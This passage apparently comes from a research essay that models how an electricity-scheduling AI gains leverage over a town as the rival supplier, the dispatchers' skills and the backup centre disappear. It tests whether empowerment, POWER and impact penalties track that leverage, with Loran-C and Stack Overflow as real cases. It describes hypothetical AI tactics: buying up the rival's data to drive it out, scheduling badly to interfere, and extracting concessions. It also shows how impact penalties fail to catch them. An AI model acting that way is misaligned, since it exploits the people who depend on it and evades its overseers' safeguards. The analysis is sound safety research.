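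It is unclear how long real people need to regain their skills. If Pedersen and colleagues are right that any loss fades once the AI is gone, experienced workers who have kept doing the job may recover quickly. The accountants had not done the automated tasks for years, so their case better illustrates the risk to a town that has left everything to the AI. Such a town may also have no skilled dispatchers left to teach new ones.

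The dispatchers may lack records as well as skill. The AI might have the only full record of which factories agreed to cut their use on cold evenings and what the town promised them in return. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* describes this kind of reliance on an AI's memory, though its argument is theoretical and still needs testing. It proposes, among other remedies, giving both sides equal access to the records. The town could require a full copy every period, which a new dispatcher could start using the same day. There is no such copy of the judgement that experienced dispatchers build up by doing the work.

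## Third case: the backup institution closes

At a loss of 5% per period, the idle dispatchers are worth less than 1 to the town after 80 periods, so we can treat their skill as gone. The town's only alternative to the AI is now the regional backup centre, which is worth 30. If the centre closes too, the town's best alternative falls to 0 and the AI's leverage rises from 70 to 100.

The AI can still run the same three plans or withhold its service, and its four option-based measures are the same as before the rival closed, when leverage was 10.

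### Why an ordinary budget closes the centre

The centre costs the town 5 per period, whether or not anyone uses it. The AI breaks down in 1% of periods, and in each of those the centre saves the town from losing 30, an average saving of 0.3 per period. A budget officer who compares 5 with 0.3 will recommend closing the centre. Counting only these savings, the AI would have to break down in one period out of six for the centre to cover its cost.

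The comparison leaves out the centre's effect on the price of the AI. Under an equal Nash split, the town gets 65 with the centre open and 50 with it closed. The centre therefore gains the town 15 per period even while idle, or 10 after the town pays for it. This gain appears in the accounts as a lower bill from the AI's owner, and no record of the centre's use would show it. If the centre closes, the bill may not rise until the contract is renewed, and by then few people will connect the increase with the closure.

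The 15 is real only if the AI or its owner actually bargains, and its size depends on how.

| How the two sides set the terms | Town's share with the centre | Town's share without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator fixes the price at 20 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Outside-option principle | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Bargaining like Anbarci and Feltovich's students | about 60 | 50 | about 10 |
| Equal Nash split | 65 | 50 | 15 |
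| One take-it-or-leave-it demand from the AI's side | 30 | 0 | 30 |

If the price is fixed, the budget officer's 0.3 is the whole benefit. The same is true if the town owns the AI, or if the owner charges every town in the country the same list price. The centre also has no bargaining value under the outside-option principle, but the Nash split is the better guide if the centre's staff could run the system during the talks.

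A council that can't tell whether the owner will ever bargain can still estimate roughly whether the centre is worth its cost. If q is the probability that the owner bargains to an equal split, the centre brings in about 0.3 + 15q per period, which exceeds its cost of 5 when q is more than about 31%. The owner also has to believe that the centre works, and may not if it has never run the system. But the town would lose 70 in a full test, because it would get a service worth 30 for one period instead of 100.

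Governments sometimes consider what an alternative does to prices. In *Terminations, Reductions, and Savings*, its list of proposed cuts for fiscal 2010, the White House asked Congress to stop funding a second Joint Strike Fighter engine, which had received $465 million in 2009. Officials had considered how much competition between two engine makers might save, but judged the financial benefit small, if any, because a second engine would cost so much to develop, produce and maintain. They may well have been right. Similarly, a backup centre that cost 20 per period and improved the town's terms by 15 wouldn't be worth keeping.

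### Who pays for a shared backup

Suppose four identical towns share a regional centre. Each pays 5 of the centre's total cost of 20 and bargains separately with the AI's owner. If one town stops paying, the others have to cover its share, but the centre still improves that town's bargaining position. The table shows what each town keeps after paying for the AI and the centre.

| Towns that pay | Cost to each payer | What a payer keeps | What a non-payer keeps |
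|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 60 | – |
| 3 | 6.7 | 58.3 | 65 |
| 2 | 10 | 55 | 65 |
| 1 | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| 0 | – | – | 50 |

The centre costs 20 and is worth 60 to the towns together. No town would keep it open alone, because that town would end up with 45 instead of 50. Two towns might keep it open together, since each would end up with 55. But each town does best if others pay, and if all four wait for somebody else to commit, the centre closes.

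The towns could agree that the centre will serve only members. A town that left would then lose its fallback, and 15 per period with it, so it has good reason to keep paying 5. This works only if the centre would refuse a non-member. In a blackout its staff might find it hard to turn away the town next door, and if the AI's owner expects them to help, the non-member gets good terms anyway. Exclusion is even harder when the backup is an open radio signal that anyone with a receiver can use.

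### The end of Loran-C

In 2010 the United States closed a backup of that kind, Loran-C, a navigation system that the Coast Guard ran from ground stations. A receiver worked out its position from small differences in how long radio pulses took to arrive from different stations. The system dated from 1957, and by the 2000s most people navigated with GPS, which uses satellites. But GPS signals are weak and easy to jam, while Loran's were strong.

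Several official bodies had therefore studied Loran as a backup. *eLoran, dead on arrival?*, an article on the boating-electronics site Panbo, quotes an independent assessment team's unanimous advice that the government complete an upgrade called eLoran and keep it as the national backup for 20 years. An earlier evaluation, which the Federal Aviation Administration cited in *The Global Loran / eLoran Infrastructure Evolution* (2014), had found that a modernised Loran could meet existing requirements for some aircraft approaches, harbour entry and precise timing. The Department of Homeland Security, the Coast Guard's parent department, endorsed Loran as a GPS backup in 2008. A year later it requested no money to run it, as Nextgov reported in *Obama proposes terminating system that backs up GPS* (2009).

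The White House listed Loran-C in the same document as the fighter engine. Ending it would save $36 million in 2010 and $190 million over five years. The White House called the technology obsolete and said it had a small group of long-standing users. It also said Loran-C, in its current state, could not back up GPS, and pointed out that several departments already had backups for their critical uses.

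Congress allowed the closure in a law of 28 October 2009, provided that the Coast Guard certified that it would not harm maritime safety and Homeland Security certified that nobody needed Loran's infrastructure as a backup to GPS. Both did so. In its notice of 7 January 2010, *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal*, the Coast Guard announced that it would begin switching off 24 stations on or about 8 February and expected all of them to be silent by 1 October. Homeland Security was still studying, according to the notice, whether critical infrastructure needed a single national backup for precise time, but the department saw no need to keep Loran running during the study.

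*Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2010) argued at the time that the $190 million figure left out the cost of demolishing the stations and cleaning up the sites. It called Loran "an orphan", which is roughly what we would expect from the shared-cost problem when many people might need a service one day but few use it now.

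The government then spent years trying to replace what it had closed. *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, an official legislative history, describes the first steps. On 15 October 2010, two weeks after the last stations were due to stop transmitting, Congress told Homeland Security to finish its study of whether GPS needed a national backup. In December 2014, Congress temporarily stopped the dismantling of Loran sites. A year later, two deputy secretaries wrote to members of Congress that the administration was working on an eLoran timing service, according to *US to Build eLoran Timing, then Navigation Network to Complement GPS Timing* (2015) by the RNT Foundation, which campaigns for GPS backups. In December 2018, a new law required the Secretary of Transportation to provide a land-based backup for GPS timing, "subject to the availability of appropriations".

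It remained unclear who would pay for eLoran. In 2023 the Transportation Department asked whether any company wanted to offer it commercially, but said the government would not necessarily subscribe, according to the RNT Foundation's *Any Interest in providing commercial eLoran?* (2023). In 2025 Sam Graves, who chaired the House transportation committee, urged the department to help a private eLoran system get started, arguing that it would need government radio spectrum but no government money to build. Britain's Ministry of Defence has gone further and ordered a deployable system based on eLoran for delivery within two years, according to the RNT Foundation's *UK MOD moving on eLoran* (2026).

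In December 2026 the United States still had no national ground-based backup for GPS. In *GPS Backup at Home* (2026), Dana Goward, president of the RNT Foundation, asked the Defense Department to build one. On 30 October a defence official had mentioned plans for "ground-based GPS" to protect military bases, but did not say whether civilians could use it.

It is not clear that closing Loran-C was a mistake. Goward, who has good reason to stress the danger, concedes that interference has not yet become a huge problem in the United States. Loran-C was also useless to a ship or a telephone network without a Loran receiver. Its value as an alternative was already close to zero for most GPS users in 2010, and the closure mainly removed the chance to raise it. The assessment team had hoped that a firm government commitment would persuade people to buy receivers.

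The closure also didn't lead to worse terms for American users, because the US government provides GPS free and doesn't bargain with them over it. This matches the fixed-price row of the table in the electricity example. But an adversary can also withhold the signal by jamming it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found in *GPS Alternatives* (2022) that vulnerabilities would remain even after the military's planned upgrades. The RNT Foundation argues that a backup would make GPS a less attractive target, a benefit that wouldn't require anyone to switch to the backup.

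The 2014 stop on dismantling makes sense in terms of leverage, because a mothballed backup can return sooner than a demolished one. Suppose the electricity centre could reopen 12 periods after the AI withdrew. The town would lose 100 in each of those periods and 70 in each period after that. Over a 60-period contract, the most it would concede is

(12 × 100 + 48 × 70) / 60 = 76 per period

If the region had demolished the centre and needed at least 60 periods to rebuild it, the town would concede up to 100. A mothballed centre, like a rival that can return, gives the town little help against a short demand.

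### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

A backup can also shrink without anyone deciding to close it. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions in public, received 207,169 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 109,120 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It received 969 in September 2026, according to *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026).

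AI can't explain the whole fall, since the monthly count of questions had almost halved before ChatGPT existed. Many programmers blame moderators who closed questions quickly and were rude to beginners. The best evidence that AI sped up the decline is an estimate by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, reported in *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), that questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. Reddit, a general discussion site, did not see a similar fall. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a fall of more than 3.4% in requests for information there.

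Basic questions have declined fastest. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, classified a sample of questions about the programming language Python. The share that were basic fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to under 7% three years after its release, while the advanced share rose from 15% to 54%. The total number of questions on the site fell so steeply over those years that the number of advanced ones almost certainly dropped too. The people best able to answer them are also leaving. A University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors over 17 months found that those with the highest reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (The News International, 2026).

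Stack Overflow's archive remains, with roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). In a reply reprinted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company objected that critics were confusing a change in how people reach knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge. That is fair for old problems, but a programmer without AI who runs into a fault in software released last month needs someone to have asked about it in public.

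*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* raises the possibility that the same reasoning has only moved to private chats and companies' internal wikis. Even if it has, the public alternative is weaker, because a programmer who loses access to an AI system can't search other people's conversations with it. This is the shared-cost problem, with effort in place of money. Each programmer who asks an AI saves time and can still read whatever others post, but leaves nothing for the next person to find.

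Stack Overflow only partly matches the town's backup centre, because AI systems also became far better at programming over the same years. Programmers can also choose among several AI suppliers or download models to run themselves. As long as they have these alternatives, the site's decline gives any one supplier little extra leverage, just as closing the centre would have left the electricity AI's leverage at 10 while the rival was still in business.

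## Finding what keeps each measure constant

The four measures based on the AI's options stayed the same through all three losses, but this was almost inevitable because the four-state model left out the town's alternatives. A fairer test would include those alternatives.

The larger model has 16 states, each combining one of the four outcomes with one of four stages, such as "plan A running in stage 1" or "service withheld in stage 4". Leverage is 10 in stage 1, when the rival is in business; 40 in stage 2, when it has left; 70 in stage 3, when the dispatchers have also lost their skill; and 100 in stage 4, when the backup centre has also closed. Stages only move forward, and for simplicity the dispatchers' gradual decline counts as a single step.

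### Three conditions

Whether the measures stay constant in this model depends mainly on three conditions:

1. The AI's actions have the same effects on the outcome at every stage.
2. The alternatives disappear whatever the AI does.
3. People treat the AI the same way throughout, so they give it no new permissions and accept no new demands as they come to need it more.

People are part of the AI's environment, so the third condition is a special case of the first. It deserves separate mention because a town that badly needs the AI has more reason to break that condition.

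In symbols, let o be the outcome, k the stage and a the AI's action, with a prime for the next period. The conditions then give

P(o′, k′ | o, k, a) = P(o′ | a) × P(k′ | k)

The first factor doesn't depend on the stage because of conditions 1 and 3, and the second doesn't depend on the action because of condition 2. If the closures have fixed dates, the second factor also depends on the date.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, call a variable exogenous if the agent's actions can't affect it. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a mobile-phone network, whose operator can adjust the settings but can't control the number of customers. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) treats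 customer demand as exogenous when the agent manages inventory.

Being exogenous in this sense satisfies only condition 2. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) describes a reservoir whose operator can't control the inflow. The same release still leaves different water levels in wet and dry weeks, because the inflow differs. Condition 1 rules out that kind of influence of the stage on the outcome.

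Condition 2 is often only approximately true. Maran and colleagues point out that a fuller reservoir may have a larger surface and lose more water to evaporation, so the operator may slightly affect the net inflow. They accept the assumption for reservoirs with nearly vertical walls and little evaporation. Similarly, an AI that serves one small town probably has little influence on whether a national rival stays in business, but an AI that serves most of the country may cause the rival to leave.

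Data can help settle which situation a town is in. Dietterich and colleagues find exogenous variables by looking for parts of the state whose next value, given their present value, is almost independent of the agent's actions. An analyst could apply the same test to closures, but a rival leaves a town only once, so the analyst would need records from many towns whose AI systems had behaved differently.

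### Why empowerment stays at 2 bits

The AI's sensor now reports both the outcome O and the stage K. The chain rule of information theory splits what the two readings reveal about the action A into two parts:

I(A; O, K) = I(A; O) + I(A; K | O)

The first term is the information in the outcome. The second is the information the next stage adds once the outcome is known. The second term is 0 because, under condition 2, the next stage has the same probabilities whichever action the AI takes. The first term doesn't depend on the present stage, because of conditions 1 and 3. Each of the four actions leads to a different outcome, so the maximum is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Empowerment is therefore 2 bits both in stage 1, when leverage is 10, and in stage 4, when leverage is 100.

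Counting sensor readings can give the wrong answer, because Salge and colleagues' logarithm rule holds only in a world without chance. Suppose the rival has an even chance of leaving before the next period. The AI might then sense any of eight combinations, so the rule would give log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The uncertainty about the next reading is 3 bits before the action is known and 1 bit afterwards, because the rival may still stay or go. The correct answer is the difference, 2 bits.

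The AI's empowerment also doesn't depend on knowing which stage it is in. Salge and colleagues explain that an agent that doesn't know its situation has at most as much empowerment as one that does, because the same action may have different effects in different situations. Under condition 1 the effects are the same at every stage, so an AI that doesn't know about the rival also has 2 bits.

When the rival leaves, the AI can no longer reach four combinations in the next period, but it can reach four others instead. The measure stays constant because empowerment does not change when one reachable state replaces another, as Krakovna and colleagues noted in their 2018 paper. They considered this a fault, since an agent could destroy something, put a different object in its place and have as much empowerment as before.

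### POWER and the distribution of rewards

Adding 12 states doesn't raise POWER, because the AI can't choose the stage and so can't reach Turner and colleagues' upper limit. That limit does rise, since the best of 16 random rewards is usually higher than the best of four. If all 16 rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, it goes from 4/5 to 16/17.

If the closures have fixed dates that the AI knows, it can choose among four states in each period, one for each outcome in the current stage. The best of four rewards averages 4/5. The AI can always switch in one step, so its choice in one period doesn't restrict the next, and every future period contributes 4/5. POWER is therefore 4/5 in every stage, at any discount factor.

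If the closure dates are uncertain, the AI has to choose a plan before it knows which stage's reward will apply. Suppose the rival has an even chance of leaving before the next period. The AI's best choice is then the outcome with the highest average of the two rewards, and the expected value of that average is 0.71 instead of 0.80. POWER would be somewhat below 0.80 until the last closure and exactly 0.80 after it. It would rise over the same period as leverage, but only because the AI could plan with more certainty. If everybody knew the closure dates in advance, the town would suffer the same loss but POWER would not rise.

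POWER also changes if the modeller allows higher rewards in some stages than in others. Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and ½ in stage 1 and between 0 and 1 afterwards, and the rival leaves with practically no warning. POWER then jumps from about 2/5 to 4/5, although the AI has the same choices as before. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER can't differ by more than 0.1 between two states that can reach each other in one step, given a discount of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1. That limit doesn't apply here because the AI can't bring the rival back.

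The jump shows that POWER doesn't exclude everything the agent can't affect. The formula leaves out the reward for the agent's current state but keeps all later rewards, including any that depend only on the stage. A bonus of 0.1 for every period in stage 4 would raise POWER in stage 4 by 0.1, whatever the AI could do.

All these results assume that the AI already knows how to use its options. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues define a second version of POWER for agents that are still learning, based on the policies they have found so far. If the electricity AI began by knowing only how to run plan A and how to withhold, this version would give 2/3, the average of the better of two rewards. It would rise to 4/5 as the AI learned to run plans B and C. If the rival left while the AI was learning, POWER and leverage would rise together without either causing the other.

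### The AUP penalty and rewards for the stage

Under condition 2, acting and doing nothing lead to the same stage, so a reward that depends only on the stage makes no difference to the AUP penalty. Dietterich and colleagues prove the general result behind this. If a reward is the sum of one part that depends on an exogenous variable and another part that covers everything else, the optimal value splits in the same way:

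V(e, x) = V_exo(x) + V_end(e, x)

Here x is the exogenous part of the state and e is the rest. The first term is the same for every policy, so it cancels when the penalty subtracts one action's value from another's. A designer could add an auxiliary reward of 1 for every period in which the backup centre is open, and the penalty for running plan A would still be 1.8 at every stage.

Dietterich and colleagues wanted to speed up learning. Rewards that an agent can't influence make it harder to tell which of its actions worked, and they proved that the agent can ignore such rewards and still find the best policy. For the electricity AI, this means ignoring how many alternatives the town has left, which alone determines the AI's leverage.

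Random auxiliary rewards give nearly the same result. Suppose each auxiliary reward gives each of the 16 states a random number between 0 and 1. Running plan A instead of withholding changes only the next period's reward, because the AI can move to any state after that. Two of these numbers differ by 1/3 on average, so each auxiliary reward adds an average of 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 to the penalty. The default set of 30 rewards in Turner and colleagues' experiments would add an average of 9 at every stage. For any particular set, the figure would vary a little between stages but be as likely to fall as to rise.

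The penalty can follow leverage if an auxiliary reward gives the same outcome different values at different stages. The clearest example is a reward equal to what the town gets, which is 100 while the AI serves it and a, the value of the best alternative, while the AI withholds. The difference between serving and withholding for one period is then the leverage, 100 − a, multiplied by the discount factor, 0.9. This gives 9, 36, 63 and 90 in the four stages, a tenfold rise.

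To write that reward, a designer would have to know what the service and its alternatives were worth. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes the choice of suitable value functions as an open problem. The baseline would also need to be "keep the present plan running". If it were "do nothing", the penalty of 90 would apply to running the service, so the AI would have the most reason to stop when the town had nobody else to provide it.

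### Relative reachability and the choice of baseline

The number of states the AI can reach falls as its leverage rises, because the AI can't return to an earlier stage. The table is based on the assumption that each stage lasts long enough for the AI to try every plan.

| Stage | Leverage | States within reach | Penalty against the inaction baseline | Penalty against the starting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
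| 1. Rival in business | 10 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Rival gone | 40 | 12 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3. Dispatchers' skill gone | 70 | 8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4. Backup centre closed | 100 | 4 | 0 | 0.75 |

The raw count of the AI's options has fallen three-quarters by the time its leverage is greatest. The inaction baseline removes this effect. The rival would have left on the same day even if the AI had withheld its service all along, so the baseline state has lost the same four combinations.

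The one exception is the last period before a closure, when the penalty is 1/16. An AI running plan A no longer has time to reach "service withheld" in the same stage, while an AI already withholding service is in that state, a difference of one state out of 16.

Under the starting-state baseline, the penalty rises with every loss, including losses the AI had no part in. That might help with tracking leverage, but it would also give an AI that could influence the rival a reason to keep the rival in business, perhaps by scheduling badly for a few weeks so that the town bought from the rival instead. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call this the interference problem and set the starting-state baseline aside because of it.

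In Krakovna and colleagues' simulated sushi restaurant, agents with this baseline interfered under both relative reachability and attainable utility. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, while agents with either inaction baseline scored close to 1. The older penalty for making the starting state unreachable caused no interference, but only because it was at its maximum whatever the agent did. In the town, that penalty would rise to its maximum of 1 when the rival left and stay there through the next two losses.

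### If the AI drives the rival out

Suppose the rival depends on a supply of weather data and will stay in business unless it loses that supply. Whichever of its four actions the AI takes, it can also buy up the data, and if it does, the rival is gone by the next period. Condition 2 no longer holds, because one of the AI's choices determines the stage.

The AI can now choose among eight distinguishable results, so its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Ignoring the later closures, its POWER is 8/9, because it can go straight to the best of eight states and stay there. Both measures count the ability to drive the rival out as an option, so once the AI has done so, its empowerment falls to 2 bits and its POWER to 4/5. Over the same period, its leverage rises from 10 to 40.

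The two penalties apply at the moment of the purchase. If the AI buys the data while running plan A, it can no longer reach four of the 16 states. All four would have stayed within reach had it withheld, so the relative reachability penalty is 4/16 = 0.25. The AUP penalty for the same action is still 1.8 if the auxiliary rewards concern only the four outcomes. If there is also an auxiliary reward of 1 for every period the rival is in business, the AI gives up 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 by driving the rival out, which raises the penalty to 10.8. Such a reward cancelled out as long as the AI had no influence over the stage.

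These figures show that the AI caused a loss, but they are a poor measure of how much the loss matters to the town. The reachability penalty would still be 0.25 if the rival's service had been worth 61 instead of 90, although its exit would then have raised leverage by only 1. The penalty also depends on how the modeller divides the world. If the AI could remove each of the three alternatives separately, the model would need 4 × 8 = 32 states, because there are eight combinations of remaining alternatives. Removing any one alternative would put half of the states out of reach. The penalty would therefore be 0.5 both for removing the rival, which raises leverage by 30, and for closing the backup centre while the rival was still in business, which doesn't raise leverage.

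With an inaction baseline, the penalty for a loss can also disappear over time. If the AI only hastened the exit of a rival that would have left ten periods later anyway, the baseline state loses the same four combinations at that point, and the penalty returns to 0. That seems right if the exit was certain, but the town may have signed a long contract on bad terms in the meantime.

The measures also depend on whose actions count as the AI's. Naiff and Goel describe attainable utility and reachability as indexical, meaning that they measure what the agent itself can attain. If the AI's owner buys the weather data without involving the AI, the rival's exit is exogenous to the AI, and both penalties don't change. The company gains the same leverage over the town whether the AI or its owner buys the data.

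### If the service itself erodes skill

The dispatchers lose their skill because the AI does their work, so condition 2 is doubtful for the second loss even if the AI never does anything hostile. Measuring the effect requires a model that includes the dispatchers' value, and the size of the loss then depends on the baseline.

At 5% per period, service lowers the dispatchers' value of 60 by 3 points in the first period and by a total of 30 after about 13.5 periods. The plain inaction baseline compares the present with a world in which the AI never served and the dispatchers stayed in practice, so it measures the full 30-point loss. The stepwise baseline compares serving with withholding for the current period only, so it measures a loss of 3 points in the first period and about 1.5 in the fourteenth, when the dispatchers have less skill left to lose.

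The small differences add up to 30, so an agent penalised for each of them is eventually penalised for the whole loss. But the penalty in any one period doesn't measure how bad the problem has become. In the fourteenth period, the difference is 1.5 points, lower than at the start, although the town's leverage problem is far worse. The stepwise baseline is still popular. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) chooses it because it penalises each effect only once and never penalises inaction.

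Lindner and colleagues propose that when a stepwise penalty looks ahead for delayed effects, it should simulate the agent following its actual policy after its action, rather than doing nothing. This would help with the electricity AI. The penalty would compare 14 periods of service with 14 periods of inaction, and nearly the whole loss would appear in the first period's penalty.

A stepwise comparison can also remove an agent's reason to repair damage. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. From then on, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Suppose, similarly, that the town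 stops paying for its dispatchers' training six periods after the AI takes over, unless somebody reminds it. Once the AI is in place, the training ends by default, so a stepwise penalty gives the AI no reason to send the reminder. The plain inaction baseline does give it a reason, and Krakovna and colleagues recommend that baseline for avoiding delayed side effects.

An AI that uses that baseline and tries to return the world to how it would have been without the AI may undo things that people have come to rely on. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing old changes can do severe harm, because others have made decisions based on them. The scheduler could move the dispatchers back towards 60 by withholding its service so that they had to practise. Doing this for one planned period in ten might be good for the town, but it would not be good to withdraw the service suddenly after 30 periods, when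 the rival is gone and the dispatchers are worth 13.

"Do nothing" also becomes a worse standard of safety as the alternatives disappear. Lindner and colleagues observe that inaction is safe for a cleaning robot but likely to cause a crash for an agent driving a car on a motorway. The electricity AI is more like the robot at first, because the town loses only 10 per period if the AI withdraws while the rival can step in. By stage 4 the town loses 100, and the AI is more like the driver. The formula assigns inaction a penalty of 0 in both stages.

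### If the AI's actions have different effects at different stages

Condition 1 can fail in either direction. Suppose plan C uses the rival's batteries, and the rival takes them when it leaves. The AI then has three outcomes left, so its empowerment falls to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits and its POWER to 3/4. If the other plans are still worth 100 to the town, leverage rises from 10 to 40 at the same time. The two penalties for running plan A don't change, because the AI can't reach plan C's outcome whether it acts or not.

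Noisy sensing can push empowerment the other way. Suppose the AI can only serve or withhold, and it senses the result through a meter that reads "good supply" or "poor supply". While the rival is in business, it steps in whenever the AI withholds, so the supply hardly changes and the meter is wrong 20% of the time. When no alternative is left, withholding causes a blackout, and the meter is wrong only 1% of the time. If e is the error rate, the capacity of such a channel is

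1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

This gives 0.28 bits at an error rate of 20% and 0.92 bits at 1%. For less regular noise, there may be no simple formula. Salge and colleagues describe a standard algorithm that finds the capacity by repeated approximation.

In this version, empowerment rises as the town loses its alternatives, because the rival used to reduce the effects of the AI's actions. Without the rival, those actions make a bigger difference to what the AI senses. But empowerment is still a poor guide to leverage. With two outcomes it can't exceed 1 bit, however much the town stands to lose, and with a perfect meter it would stay at 1 bit throughout.

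Most of the rise in empowerment may also come before most of the rise in leverage. Suppose the meter measures the town's loss with a normally distributed error, and reports "poor supply" when the measured loss is more than half the true loss from withholding. If it is wrong 20% of the time when the true loss is 10, it will be wrong only about 0.04% of the time when the true loss is 40. Empowerment would then rise from 0.28 to 0.995 bits when the rival left. The next two closures would add 60 to leverage but at most 0.005 bits to empowerment.

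### Conditions for each measure

The values in the second column hold at every stage if the effects of the AI's actions and the way people treat it don't change.

| Measure | Constant value | What else holds it constant | What moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 2 bits | The AI has no influence over the closures and senses the outcome without error | The ability to drive out the rival (3 bits before use, 2 after); the loss of a plan (1.58 bits); a noisy sensor that detects larger effects more reliably |
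| POWER | 4/5 | The AI has no influence over the closures and knows their dates; rewards are independent and uniform | Rewards that favour some stages; uncertain dates; the ability to drive out the rival (8/9 before use, 4/5 after) |
| AUP penalty for running plan A | 1.8 | The AI has no influence over the closures; auxiliary rewards value the outcome and the stage separately | An auxiliary reward equal to what the town gets; a closure that the AI causes, if an auxiliary reward depends on the stage |
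| Relative reachability penalty for running plan A | 0 | The AI has no influence over the closures; the baseline is inaction; no closure is due in the next period | A starting-state baseline (0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 after the three losses); driving out the rival (0.25) |

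## Testing the result when humans respond to demands

The values in the last table stay constant only if people treat the AI the same way at every stage, but people who have lost their alternatives probably won't. A town that refused to give up 25 per period while it had a rival supplier will now agree. The AI can therefore bring about an outcome it couldn't before, so its option set has grown. The measures may have stayed constant only because the model left out the actions through which the AI uses its leverage.

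### Adding demands to the model

To test this, we can give the AI ten more actions, all demands, that would cost the town 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per period. The town accepts any demand no larger than the AI's leverage, and a refused demand changes nothing. Each accepted demand leads to a different outcome, in which the AI runs plan A and the town makes the concession. The calculation treats each stage as permanent.

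When leverage is 10, the town accepts only the smallest demand, which gives the AI five outcomes instead of four. By the last stage, the town accepts all ten demands.

| Leverage | Demands the town accepts | Distinct outcomes | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 2.32 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 4 | 8 | 3.00 | 0.89 |
| 70 | 7 | 11 | 3.46 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 10 | 14 | 3.81 | 0.93 |

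Empowerment and POWER now rise with leverage, as the objection says. But leverage rises tenfold, while empowerment rises by 64% and POWER by 12%. Both measures count a concession of 100 as one more outcome, just like a concession of 10, and each extra outcome adds less than the one before. Empowerment rises by 1.49 bits in all, less than the 2 bits that the four-colour lamp in the control room added.

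The AUP penalty for running plan A is still 1.8 (with one auxiliary reward for each outcome) and the relative reachability penalty is still 0, because the AI can make its demands next period whether it runs plan A now or withholds. An accepted demand for 100 has the same two penalties. The AI would therefore be penalised no more for taking the full value of its service than for running plan A without demanding anything.

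### How the list of demands affects the result

Nothing in the example requires steps of 10. The next table gives the AI's empowerment, in bits, for several ways of listing its demands.

| Demands in the model | Leverage 10 | Leverage 40 | Leverage 70 | Leverage 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 10 | 2.32 | 3.00 | 3.46 | 3.81 |
| Steps of 1 | 3.81 | 5.46 | 6.21 | 6.70 |
| Steps of 10, each combined with any of the three plans | 2.81 | 4.00 | 4.64 | 5.09 |
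| A single demand, for meter readings, that costs the town 25 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Steps of 10, if the AI can tell refused demands apart | 3.81 | 3.81 | 3.81 | 3.81 |

An AI with leverage of 10 has 3.81 bits of empowerment if the modeller lists its demands in steps of 1. An AI with leverage of 100 has the same empowerment if the steps are 10. With the finer steps of 1, empowerment rises by 76% over the three losses, but POWER rises by only 6%, from 0.93 to 0.99, because it was already close to its maximum of 1.

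Making the steps ever finer would raise empowerment without limit. Salge and colleagues note more generally that an agent with continuous actions and noiseless sensors can have infinite empowerment, so the modeller has to add an assumption, such as a level of noise, to get a meaningful number. They also warn that rounding can create differences that don't exist in the world. In the electricity example, with steps of 10, a rise in leverage from 10 to 19 doesn't change empowerment, but a rise from 19 to 20 does.

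As the steps between demands shrink, the difference in empowerment between the first and last stages approaches log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so empowerment comes to follow leverage on a logarithmic scale. But to list demands in such fine steps, the modeller has to know how much the town would lose by meeting each one. To count the outcomes, the modeller also has to know which demands the town would accept. With both pieces of information, the modeller can determine the AI's leverage without calculating empowerment.

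In the last row of the table, a refused demand does change something. For example, the AI might receive a letter refusing its demand for 70, which it can distinguish from a refusal of 80. All ten demands then lead to different sensor readings at every stage, so empowerment is constant again. Salge and colleagues describe an extreme version in which an agent senses every action it has ever taken. Its empowerment is then the logarithm of its number of possible action sequences, wherever it is. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version of empowerment has a similar effect, because it counts the whole path of states and the two parties act simultaneously. A demand has to become part of the state before the other party can answer it, so different demands produce different paths even if they are all refused.

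POWER can follow leverage exactly if the modeller chooses suitable rewards. Suppose a larger concession better serves every goal the AI might have. A concession of x earns a reward of w × x/100, where w is a random number between 0 and 1, and nothing else earns a reward. The AI's best option is always the largest demand the town will accept, so POWER is 0.05, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.50 in the four stages, a tenfold rise. The assumption that larger concessions are always better is reasonable for a company that wants money. But POWER follows leverage here only because the modeller has put the size of the concessions into the rewards, as with the AUP reward based on what the town gets.

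### Does empowerment cover social status?

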